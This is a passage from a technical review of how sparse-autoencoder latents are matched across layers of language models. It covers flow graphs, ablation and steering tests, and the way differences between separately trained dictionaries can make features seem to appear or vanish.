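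Results for the four datasets differed mainly in the later layers. The researchers note that the Python code contains the least natural language and the children's stories use the simplest language, but they don't test whether this causes the difference.

A latent can also belong to different groups on different tokens. For example, a latent that was "From ATT" on one token had a 45% probability of also appearing in "From RES & ATT". Many latents also appeared in "From nowhere" on at least one token. A latent's origin therefore depends on the token, but a graph built from decoder weights gives each latent one fixed set of predecessors.

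Laptev and colleagues propose estimating the most likely groups for each latent. This would take much more text than the 5,000 tokens they used, because many latents rarely fire.

### What changes with Llama Scope

The Gemma results probably understate the role of attention. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs work in a different space from the residual stream, so Laptev and colleagues trained new ones on the attention output at every layer. Few groups had an active attention predecessor. When they repeated the analysis with Llama Scope, a collection of ready-made SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, attention became one of the main sources and the groups were more equal in size.

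In their main text, they still treat the rarity of attention groups as partly real, because the pattern over depth was similar in the two models. In an appendix, they conclude that their attention SAEs were perhaps not trained well enough and that the Llama Scope results are probably more accurate. The appendix's explanation seems closer to the truth, although the two sets of results differ in model, dictionaries and training method. If an attention dictionary lacks the right latents, features that attention creates will end up in other groups, so weak attention SAEs could also have inflated the "From nowhere" group.

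Llama also showed three ranges of depth, at layers 0–8, 9–16 and 17–31, and "From RES" again increased towards the end. The cosine scores separated Llama's groups slightly less well than Gemma's. Laptev and colleagues didn't build flow graphs for Llama. Neuronpedia had no labels for Llama Scope or the new Gemma attention SAEs, so any attention latents that appear in a Gemma graph have no labels to help interpret them.

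### Graphs of other models

Chaining matches works only if most latents have a close neighbour in the next dictionary. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) found that few do in Geneformer, a transformer that processes gene activity in single cells. Only 2–3% of latents matched one at the next layer by decoder direction, and no latent from layer 0 had a match beyond layer 11.

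When Kendiukhov linked latents by activity instead, nearly all of them had connections. The measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

A PMI above 3 means that two latents fire together more than eight times as often as they would by chance. Between layers 0 and 5, 5 and 11, and 11 and 17, at least 97.4% of latents had such a link. In scGPT, a similar model, the share fell as low as 62.9% for connections into the last layer.

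Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer rebuilds its biological content at every layer instead of carrying it forward. This is possible, but the activity links are weak evidence for it. Each latent needs only one partner among more than 4,500 candidates, and PMI is unreliable for rare latents. If two latents each fire at 50 of the 500,000 positions in the sample, one chance overlap gives them a PMI of 7.6. Differences between the separately trained dictionaries could also partly explain the low share of decoder matches.

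*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) instead used interventions to find edges between latents in Geneformer. It reports ablating each of 4,065 layer-5 latents in 20 cells and measuring the effects on latents at layers 6, 11 and 17. Counting only large, consistent effects gave 1,393,850 edges, or about 343 per ablated latent, and only eight ablated latents had none. A flow graph keeps at most three predecessors for each residual latent, so it omits almost all the effects in a language model if they are spread anywhere near this widely.

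Most of the strong effects that Droste and colleagues found in Pythia-160M involved a residual latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity close to zero with that of the later latent. A flow graph would omit the edges for these effects, because it keeps only the residual latent with the most similar direction.

Other graphs focus on a few latents. *Features have life history. And we should care* centres a graph on about 50 latents that stayed stable through most of training, with edges based on overlapping firing patterns at four layers. The early latents respond to word structure and the boundaries between bytes, and the later ones to how a text is organised. By the end of training, paths from these latents reached 64% of active latents in Pythia-160M and 53% in Pythia-410M. This broad reach is partly expected, because latents that fire on many tokens overlap with many others.

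Vision researchers have built similar graphs. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) finds the concepts that a network uses at each layer for a class of images and weights the connections between them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is closer to the work on language models because it uses a separate SAE for the residual stream at every layer of three image transformers. People labelled its 6,600 latents by hand. Across the layers, the labels progress from colours and lines to objects, and the middle layers were the hardest to interpret.

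This vision method also works backward, but it links latents by contributions estimated from gradients instead of by decoder cosine. The gradients measure how a small change in one latent would affect the next latent and the model's output. The method starts with the last-layer latents that matter most for a chosen class, selects the latents one layer earlier that contribute most to them, and repeats this down to the first layer. The graph can therefore keep many latents per layer, but it depends on the image and the class.

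In a test on 1,500 images, the selected latents recovered 82–94% of the model's score for the class, averaged over graphs of different sizes. Randomly chosen latents recovered 27–30%. Ablating the selected latents at one layer reduced the activations of the selected latents in later layers by about 54%, but random graphs also showed a reduction of 31–36%.

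## Does a match mean that one feature causes the next?

In the particle-physics flow graph, an edge links the Dark Matter latent at layer 6 to the measurement latent at layer 7 because no other latent at layer 6 has a decoder direction closer to that of the measurement latent. An edge like this doesn't show that the earlier latent causes the later one. To find out whether it has any effect, researchers have to change the earlier latent inside the running model and measure what happens to the later one.

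### Three claims that can come apart

"These two latents match" can mean that their decoder directions are similar, that they fire on the same tokens, or that removing the earlier one changes the later one. Often all three are true. Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-2 and found that, for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine explained 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents fired.

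*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that comparing decoder directions leaves out the encoder, which controls when a latent fires. Two latents with similar decoder directions may therefore fire on different inputs.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested whether matched latents have causal effects in a toy model whose true features were known. All 22 features the model represented well matched a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.90. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present, so removing them did nothing. In a well-trained SAE, this was true of two. One of the inert latents had a cosine of 0.9998 with its feature.

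Two latents can also fire together because both respond to the same earlier information, without either affecting the other. Balcells and colleagues accept that this could explain any of their correlations, though they think it more plausible that the earlier latent usually contributes to the later one. A latent can also affect another with a completely different direction, as when an MLP reads one feature and writes a new one.

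Ablating an earlier latent can have the same clear effect on a later one whether the block between them uses one feature to compute another or a single feature persists across both layers. Suppose the block adds nothing to the stream. Removing the earlier latent then lowers the later latent's encoder value by the earlier latent's direct contribution, $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$. If both latents represent the same persisting feature, this number is large, and the later latent may switch off. In that case, the earlier latent is a cause only in the sense that the feature was already there.

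### Removing latents one at a time in GPT-2

Balcells and colleagues tested whether their similarity measures predict the effect of an ablation. They encoded the residual stream at one layer of GPT-2 small, set one latent to zero, and decoded the result. An SAE never reconstructs the stream perfectly, so they also added back the original reconstruction error. Otherwise the next layer would have reacted to the SAE's mistakes as well as to the missing latent. With the error restored, the procedure simply subtracts the latent's contribution:

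$$(\hat{x} - z_i d_i) + (x - \hat{x}) = x - z_i d_i$$

The model then ran on to the next layer, where they measured the average change in the matched latent and took its absolute value.

Removing two latents at once would mix their effects, so each ablation needs its own run, which made testing all 6 billion pairs impractical. For each of the four similarity measures, the researchers instead divided the scores into ten equal ranges and drew ten pairs from each range at each of the 11 steps between layers. This gave about 1,100 pairs per measure. The sample gives high scores as much weight as low ones, although almost all pairs score close to zero.

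The average effect rose with similarity for all four measures, though the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. Balcells and colleagues call the measures "at least weak indicators" of causal effect and advise treating their graph as mainly correlational.

The relationship may look loose partly because the effect was measured as a change in raw activation, and some latents reach far higher activations than others. A drop of 2 could switch one latent off completely and barely affect another. Dividing each change by the latent's usual activation might have shown a closer relationship.

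The researchers mention another limitation, which they take from *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024). If two earlier latents can each activate a later one without the other, removing just one of them changes nothing, so neither looks like a cause. Mueller gives the example of two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown.

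This probably happens less often between residual-stream latents than the illustration suggests. The latents' contributions to a later encoder value add up, so removing one of two equal contributors should roughly halve the total. Mueller notes that causes in neural networks are often additive, and that nobody had yet demonstrated fully redundant causes in a large language model. There is better evidence for backup mechanisms, in which one component takes over only after another has been removed. An ablation would underestimate the importance of the component that normally performs the function, and would miss the backup.

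### Switching off predecessors in Gemma

Laptev and colleagues tested their flow graphs more directly in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. They took 35 web texts, picked five random tokens from each, and sampled up to 25 active residual latents per token at each of layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, for a total of 13,106. For each latent, they looked for active predecessors in the previous residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. They then subtracted a predecessor's contribution at that token and checked whether the target latent still fired.

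They compared four ways of choosing the predecessor:

| Method | What they removed |
|---|---|
| Top-1 | The latent with the most similar decoder direction |
| Top-5 | All of the five most similar latents |
| Random | One of the five most similar latents, chosen at random |
| Permutation | The latent's partner in a one-to-one matching |

One measure of success was how often the target switched off when it had an active predecessor. The other was the activation change, $1 - z_{\text{new}}/z_{\text{old}}$, which is 1 if the target switches off and 0 if its activation stays the same. A target whose activation falls from 8 to 2 scores 0.75.

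Removing the most similar latent (top-1) switched off the target much more often than removing a randomly chosen one. Laptev and colleagues conclude that the most similar latent carries information about causes. For predecessors in the MLP and attention outputs, removing all five similar latents worked about as well as removing only the closest. The two methods differed mainly when a residual predecessor was active together with one from another part of the block. Laptev and colleagues say little about permutation matching, so the test doesn't help much in choosing between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching.

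The result supports the matches, but the random baseline makes it hard to say how strongly. All five candidates resemble the target, and the random choice is the top match one time in five. The geometry also gives the closest latent some advantage. If the target's encoder vector pointed the same way as its decoder direction, subtracting a latent with activation 10 and a cosine of 0.9 would lower the target's encoder value by 9, while subtracting one with the same activation and a cosine of 0.3 would lower it by only 3. A more informative control would remove an unrelated active latent or a random vector of the same length.

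The geometry doesn't guarantee that ablating the earlier feature will deactivate the target, because the block could rebuild the feature from other information. Successful deactivations are therefore evidence that the model carries these features forward in the stream.

The switching rate also depends on the SAE's thresholds. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so a latent with a threshold of 5 and an activation of 6 switches off when its encoder value falls to 4.5. Both measures would count this as total success, although three quarters of the signal the latent detects is still in the stream.

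The test covers only latents with at least one active predecessor, so it leaves out the "From nowhere" latents, the largest group in the researchers' survey of where latents come from.

### When several predecessors are active

Removing one predecessor reduced the target's activation most when no other predecessor was active. When another was active, the target usually stayed on, and in most of these cases the researchers had to remove every predecessor to switch it off. They suggest that such combinations behave like circuits, but simple addition would explain the pattern just as well. If the earlier stream contributes 6 to a latent's encoder value and the MLP contributes 4, removing one leaves the other's contribution, even if the two don't interact.

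One finding does suggest that predecessors interact. When a target had both a residual predecessor and one in the MLP or attention output, removing the residual predecessor sometimes switched off the other predecessor too. This happened about as often as the target itself switched off. In those cases, the MLP or attention layer seems to have been responding to the residual predecessor, so removing it blocked both routes to the target.

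However, the target often kept firing after its known predecessors were gone. For many groups, the target was about as likely to stay active, and so be classed as "From nowhere", as to switch off. Laptev and colleagues take this as a sign that their method misses some causes, which could include information that attention brings in from other tokens, latents with dissimilar directions, and computations in much earlier layers. They intervened on only one token, so attention could still have copied related information from the rest of the text.

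A few targets gained a new predecessor in the attention output after an intervention on the MLP. Attention runs before the MLP in Gemma, so removing something from the MLP's output shouldn't change the attention output. The researchers dismiss these cases as sporadic, but a small error in the procedure could also explain them.

In another variation, the researchers gradually scaled down all available predecessors instead of removing them. The target's activation didn't fall in proportion, which they interpret as further evidence of alternative pathways. A JumpReLU threshold would also produce this pattern, because the latent's activation falls gradually and then drops to zero. They also found that the model's loss rose more when they weakened a residual and an MLP predecessor together than when they weakened a residual predecessor alone. This is only weak evidence that the MLP is especially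 important, since weakening two latents normally does more damage than weakening one.

### Steering along a flow graph

Laptev and colleagues also used flow graphs to steer the model, because they expected many small changes across layers to disturb it less than one large change. In one experiment, they tried to suppress a theme they called "Scientific concepts and entities". They chose ten latents by their labels, most of them in layers 18 to 24, built a flow graph from each, and kept the matched latents whose labels still fitted the theme. They then suppressed these latents while the model completed a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics.

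They compared three interventions: on the ten original latents, on all the chosen latents at one layer, and on all the chosen latents from layer 0 up to a given layer (the cumulative method). GPT-4o mini rated each text from 0 to 5 for coherence and for the presence of the theme, and the researchers combined the ratings as

$$(1 - \text{theme}) \times \text{coherence}$$

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The matched latents did better than the original ten and were less sensitive to the strength of the intervention. The cumulative method did best.

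The combined score can hide a loss of quality. A text with no science in it but a coherence of 0.6 scores 0.6, and so does a perfectly coherent text with a theme rating of 0.4. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of matching, because the graphs supplied more latents, at more layers, and a person had checked their labels. Latents chosen at every layer by label alone might have worked equally well.

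The loss of coherence was clearer when the researchers tried to *promote* a theme. They used four latents from the steering study by Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, all at layer 12. From the prompt "I think", the model wrote up to 36 tokens while they added the matched decoder directions at every token. Because the additions accumulate from layer to layer, they tried reducing the strength with depth, for instance by

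$$s' = s\,e^{-0.05\,l}$$

at layer $l$, which cuts it to about 29% by layer 25. Even so, cumulative steering usually made the theme stronger and the text worse. For some themes, the best single layer wasn't layer 12, where the original latent was. In a smaller experiment on a research-methods theme, the best results came from layer 5, although none of the ten original latents was there. The researchers hadn't tuned the settings properly for that experiment and warn that its conclusion might change.

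All of these results depend on one language model's ratings. For the promotion task, the model was instructed to count any explainable connection to the subject, so a text in Latin would score highly for the history of Rome. A high rating could therefore mean that the text had drifted to something loosely associated with the theme. The reported figures are also the best across many layers and strengths, which favours methods with more settings to try.

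Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) ran better controls in a later study, *CircuitSteer*. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with linked latents at four or five layers. They linked two latents if both were active on the same input and their decoder cosine was above 0.10, a very lenient cutoff, and kept the 30 links most specific to a behaviour. They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the reduction in the unwanted behaviour, with a dash where the text became too repetitive or incoherent to count.

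| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| No similarity requirement | – | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Only opposed directions | – | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| One layer only | – | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| Random projection instead of an SAE | – | 0.062 | – | – |

Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that similar directions are necessary for stable steering across layers. The table supports this for sycophancy in Gemma, where only the full method worked. But dropping the similarity requirement improved the toxicity result in Gemma, and steering at a single layer did at least as well as the full method in both Llama tests. A random projection also achieved most of the full method's reduction in Gemma's toxicity.

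So successful steering is weak evidence about any particular edge. It shows that adding these vectors changes the text, and the researchers say their criteria only approximate causal influence between latents. In an extreme case from the toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, adding a latent's direction reliably changed the output even though the latent never fired for the feature in question. Ablating that latent had no effect.

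### The causes that cosine similarity misses

Whereas the tests so far start from a match and check whether it is causal, Droste and colleagues started from effects and asked how many of them matching would have found. They studied triples of latents in Pythia-160M, written $s + u \rightarrow t$, where $s$ is in the residual stream after layer 7, $u$ is in layer 8's MLP output, and the target $t$ is in the residual stream after layer 8. They trained their own TopK SAEs, with 33,024 latents each.

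To find candidates, they encoded the stream after layer 8 twice on each token, once as it was and once with the MLP's output subtracted. The difference between the target's two activations, $\Delta z_t$, is how much the MLP changed the target. They kept the triples with the largest values of $|z_s\, z_u\, \Delta z_t|$ on each token.

Next they removed rare combinations and ranked the rest by the interaction score, which also separates AND from OR patterns. Suppose the target averages 5 when both $s$ and $u$ are active, 1 when $s$ is active, 1 when $u$ is active, and 0.1 overall, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score is $(5 - 1 - 1 + 0.1)/0.5 = 6.2$, so the combination predicts the target far better than either latent does.

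For the causal test, the researchers subtracted the contribution of $u$ on tokens where both $s$ and $u$ were active, then encoded the altered stream again. The ablation score is

$$A_z = \frac{E[z_t \mid s,u] - E[\tilde{z}_t \mid s,u]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)}$$

where $\tilde{z}_t$ is the target's activation after the removal. A strong effect is one with $|A_z|$ of at least 2, whether the target rose or fell.

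A high cosine between the MLP latent and the target was a good sign of a strong effect, but it found few of them:

| Cosine between $u$ and $t$ | Triples | Strong | Share that are strong | Share of all strong triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| At least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| Any | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% | 100% |

A cutoff of 0.7 has high precision but very low recall. Only 3,211 triples pass it, so even if all of them were strong, they would make up only 8.4% of the strong triples. Including triples whose residual latent's cosine passes the cutoff roughly doubles the number, but this still leaves out the 88% of strong triples with both cosines below 0.7.

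The 0.7 cutoff is also stricter than the one used in a flow graph. Laptev and colleagues kept MLP latents with cosines as low as 0.15 for steering, and many of the strong triples in Pythia have a moderate cosine between $u$ and $t$. So a flow graph with lenient cutoffs might include more of these effects than the 88% figure suggests, provided the MLP latent was the target's closest match.

### What the triples do and don't test

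Pythia adds the MLP's output directly to the residual stream, so no further computation happens between the MLP latent and the target. Ablating $u$ changes the target's encoder value by $z_u\,(d_u \cdot e_t)$, which depends only on the activation of $u$ and the weights of the two SAEs. A strong effect with a low decoder cosine can therefore arise in three ways. The target's encoder vector may differ from its decoder direction, $u$ may be so active that a modest overlap is enough, or the ablation may change which latents TopK selects.

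Ablation scores could depend a good deal on whether the SAEs use TopK. Li set single latents to zero in five pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models and found that this changed which latents were selected at the next layer 74–89% of the time. Latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5%. With TopK, a tiny change in the residual stream can drop a latent near the cutoff from a substantial activation to zero, which would produce a large ablation score.

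Such effects may also have little influence on the model's output. In Li's test on subject–verb agreement, the latents that entered the selection accounted for only 8% of the intervention's effect on the output. Because of this, and because rare latents have small standard deviations, it is hard to know how many of the 38,125 strong effects are important.

The experiment also never removes $s$ and measures $t$, so it can't show that the effect of $u$ depends on $s$, as the idea of a joint cause implies. Showing that would require comparing the effect of removing $u$ when $s$ is active and when it isn't. Because $s$ is never removed, one strong link from an MLP latent to a target can also appear in many triples, once for each residual latent that tends to be active at the same time. The number of separate causal links is therefore probably well below 38,125.

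A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the residual latent matters. Droste and colleagues took the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of $s$ and $u$, removed $s$, and measured the change in $u$. Here the MLP does run between $s$ and $u$. In 91.9% of pairs, $u$ fell by at least two standard deviations, and the median fall was 40.6 standard deviations. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, a latent that fires on about one token in 1,650, always with the same strength, would fall by that much when it switched off completely. These pairs came from the top of the ranking, so they don't represent typical pairs, but they show that some MLP latents depend heavily on a particular earlier latent.

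The researchers repeated the main experiment between layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using ready-made SAEs. To save time, they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

| | Pythia-160M | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

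Cosine similarity did much better in Gemma. When Droste and colleagues instead ranked the triples by the cosine between $u$ and $t$, the top 30,000 included 68.2% of the known strong effects. Ranking by the cosine between $s$ and $t$ included only 13.8%, barely more than the roughly 13% expected from a random selection of the same size. That isn't surprising, since the test removes the MLP latent and not the residual one.

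The two models' percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Gemma figures cover only the most promising 13% of the triples, and the SAEs, model sizes and layers also differ. Both experiments cover a single MLP and leave out attention, and the filtering discards most candidates before any test. The recall figures are therefore shares of the effects this procedure found, not of all the causes in the model.

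### A record of persistence, not a circuit

The triples contain almost no evidence about persistence, so the 88% figure doesn't show that matching by decoder direction mostly fails. A feature that passes through layer 8 unchanged has a $\Delta z_t$ of zero, so it never becomes a candidate. The residual latent in a triple also needn't be the target's nearest neighbour. A target could have an almost identical predecessor at layer 7, with a cosine of 0.95, and still appear in dozens of triples with other residual latents that affect it through the MLP.

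The deactivation tests in Gemma broadly support persistence. Removing a predecessor had the largest effect when it was the target's only active one. The triples have low cosine similarities, as we'd expect if features really change, since a new feature shouldn't resemble the ones that produced it.

A flow graph links features with similar directions, so it also omits much of what a circuit diagram should contain. A circuit has to include the causes of each change, even when their directions are unrelated. Mueller describes an example from Pythia-70M, a latent that helps the model continue numbered lists. When researchers looked only for latents that affected the model's final answer, this latent seemed to have no earlier cause. Mueller searched instead for whatever affected the latent itself and found a series of steps: latents for particular numbers at layer 0, for sequences of numbers at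 layer 1, and for *increasing* sequences at layer 2. Other latents detected the commas between the numbers. There is little reason to expect a comma latent and a counting latent to have similar directions, so a graph of nearest neighbours would probably miss the connection.

Also, if A affects B and B affects C, A doesn't necessarily affect C. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but didn't survive because of the boulder. In a network, A might activate both B, which supports C, and something else that suppresses C. Mueller therefore recommends reading each edge as a claim about only the two nodes it connects, unless A can affect C only through B.

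A causal link is more plausible in a chain of one persisting feature, because each step passes on nearly the same vector. But Laptev and colleagues' deactivation tests cover only single steps, even for these chains. A whole path would need its own test, such as removing the particle-physics latent at layer 8 and measuring the one at layer 16. Mueller also recommends the reverse intervention, activating a latent where it would normally be inactive. If adding the layer-8 latent to a text about cooking activated its matches all the way to layer 16, that would be much stronger evidence for the path than eight consecutive high cosines.

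## How much of a feature's appearing or vanishing is produced by the dictionaries?

When a latent at layer 10 has no match at layer 11, the block between them may have changed the feature. Alternatively, the network may have left the feature alone, and the two training runs may have divided similar activations into latents in different ways. The failed match looks the same in both cases, so researchers need to know how often matching fails when the activations come from the same layer. They can measure this by training two SAEs on that layer and matching their latents.

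### Two dictionaries for one layer

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents one to one twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Two SAEs trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30% of them. Two SAEs trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42%.

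The similarities formed two groups, one high and one low, so most of the unshared latents don't seem to have fallen just short of a match. Adding SAEs trained from other seeds slowly increased the share of latents with a match, but with nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these latents have good descriptions. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responds to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and the similarity between the two is only 0.10. If these SAEs had come from neighbouring layers, a researcher might naturally have concluded that the model stops representing legal citations from one layer to the next.

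Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a larger version of this experiment, with 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, about 75% did. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

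The unstable latents of one SAE span nearly the same subspace as those of another, though their individual directions differ. A toy model by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests why. It had 80 features in general positions in 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well, so different training runs find different sets. The researchers don't claim that all instability in real models arises this way, but where it does, a failed match means the SAEs represent the same information with different latents.

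### What makes two dictionaries agree

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs shared fewer latents when they had more latents in total or more active at once, and shared more when they trained for longer. The overlap was fairly constant across the middle layers of Pythia and lower in the early and last layers.

The results of Gerasimov and colleagues for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents also vary a good deal between layers and models:

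| Model | Layer | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% |

Dictionary size had a less regular effect here than in the earlier study. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the stable share at all three Gemma layers but raised it at layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia. At layer 7 of Pythia, the unstable share jumped to 47%.

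Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, against the pessimistic reading, that better training choices can make SAEs much more consistent. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and kept the settings that gave the best agreement between three seeds. Latents paired one to one had an average decoder cosine of 0.80. This doesn't directly contradict the 42%, which is a share of matched latents rather than an average similarity. But about 83% of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58, which is a real improvement even allowing for the looser criterion and the smaller dictionary.

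They also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose an SAE rebuilds every activation exactly from $k$ latents, and no two different combinations of $k$ latents give the same vector. Then, with suitable data, any two such dictionaries of the same size must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. But real SAEs always leave some error, and the theorem relies on a set of $k\binom{M}{k}^2$ examples, which is about $10^{363}$ for $M = 16{,}384$ latents with $k = 64$ active. So the theorem helps explain why sparsity encourages agreement, but we can't use it to predict how much to expect.

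The three studies disagree about which kind of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK among the best, while the other two found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more consistent. In a separate comparison on GPT-2 by Gerasimov and colleagues, 9.8% of TopK latents were unstable, against 0.3% for a ReLU SAE with nearly the same L0, but the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (83% against 89%). Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many latents that almost never fire, which lowered their average consistency and may explain the disagreement among the three studies.

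Training the dictionaries on more data makes their features more stable, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the share of unstable features in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8%. Even a well-trained pair of dictionaries will therefore make some features seem to appear or vanish when the model's own features have not changed.

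### When a 30% match rate means no change

Suppose two SAEs for layer 10, trained with different seeds, match on 300 of every 1,000 latents, and an SAE for layer 11 also matches 300 of every 1,000 latents at layer 10. The 700 unmatched latents are then no evidence of change between the layers, because 700 also go unmatched between the two dictionaries for layer 10, where no feature could have vanished.

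This is the control that any count of vanished features needs. Let $b$ be the match rate between two dictionaries for the same layer, $m$ the rate between neighbouring layers, and $p$ the share of features that really persist. If persisting features match as often as features in general do, then

$$m = b\,p, \qquad p = \frac{m}{b}$$

The same match rate between layers can therefore mean very different things:

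| Same-layer rate | Next-layer rate | Vanished, simple count | Vanished, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| 42% | 30% | 70% | 29% |
| 75% | 30% | 70% | 60% |

The correction is rough. If blocks mostly replace features that SAEs don't reliably reproduce, $m/b$ would overstate how much persists. Each layer also has its own baseline, so a careful study would measure it at both layers being compared.

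Both comparisons must use the same measure and cutoff. They should also leave out dead latents, which have no match for reasons unrelated to the layers. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, excludes latents whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. The second dictionary for layer 10 should have the same width and L0 as the one for layer 11. Otherwise the baseline won't include any mismatch that these settings cause.

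The control requires training one extra SAE per layer, which roughly doubles the training. The published persistence figures don't seem to include it. We can't interpret the 2–3% match rate in Geneformer, for example, without knowing whether two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds would match on 3% of their features or 60%.

With more seeds, researchers can follow only the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 SAEs for each layer of GPT-2 and looked for next-layer matches with a cosine of at least 0.7. Stable latents had such a match much more often than unstable ones. Some of the apparent turnover between layers therefore comes from latents that a second SAE for the same layer wouldn't have reproduced either. Part of the difference between stable and unstable latents could still be real, because stable latents fire more than twice as often, and common features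 may persist through more layers.

Counting latents also exaggerates the importance of the unstable ones. In GPT-2, removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Many of the unstable latents had descriptions based on spelling, such as words containing "Tro".

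Gemma Scope has the opposite problem, because all of its SAEs started from the same random seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Some directions at different layers could therefore match simply because they stayed close to a common starting point. Paulo and Belrose think SAE Match's success probably depends on the shared seed.

One result suggests that a common starting point for the dictionaries has a limited effect. If latents had stayed near where they started, latent 500 at layer 10 would still resemble latent 500 at layer 11, but Balagansky and colleagues found a high error when they paired latents by index. Training dictionaries on two neighbouring Gemma layers with different seeds would settle the question.

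### Splits and disappearances without a change in the network

Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes showed that a wider SAE at the next layer can make latents appear to split when the network has changed nothing. Using the same width for both layers removes the most obvious cause of such apparent splits, but two SAEs of equal width can still divide features differently.

Song and colleagues showed this with synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They gave each SAE 160 latents to represent 80 features. The latents matched the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77 because they used their spare latents differently.

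In another experiment, with far more features than latents, common features got a disproportionate share of the dictionary. A group of features that was twice as frequent as another got about 2.6 times as many latents. Similarly, if a block adds many new features to the stream, an SAE of the same size could have fewer latents left for the old ones. It may then combine several that the previous SAE kept apart, which would look like a merge.

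Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's firings, can look like either a disappearance or a split, depending on the measure. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words starting with L and another for "lion". Suppose the general latent fires on 100 tokens at layer 10. At layer 11, "lion" and similar latents have taken over 40 of them, so the general latent fires on only 60. If latents are either on or off, the general latent's correlation between the two layers is about $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.77$. Under the 0.95 cutoff that Balcells and colleagues used, the general latent would count as having vanished.

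Matching by decoder cosine would probably still pair the two general latents, because their direction doesn't have to change. But it can also make the general latent seem to have split into a copy of itself and a latent for "lion". When the "lion" latent fires alone, it has to supply the "starts with L" information, so its decoder direction must include some of that feature's direction. An equal mixture would have a cosine of 0.71 with the general latent, just enough to pass the 0.7 cutoff.

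Running the layer-10 SAE on layer 11's activations, as Järve and colleagues did with image models, could show whether the dictionaries produced the feature's apparent change. If the feature hasn't changed, the layer-10 latent should still fire on about 100 tokens.

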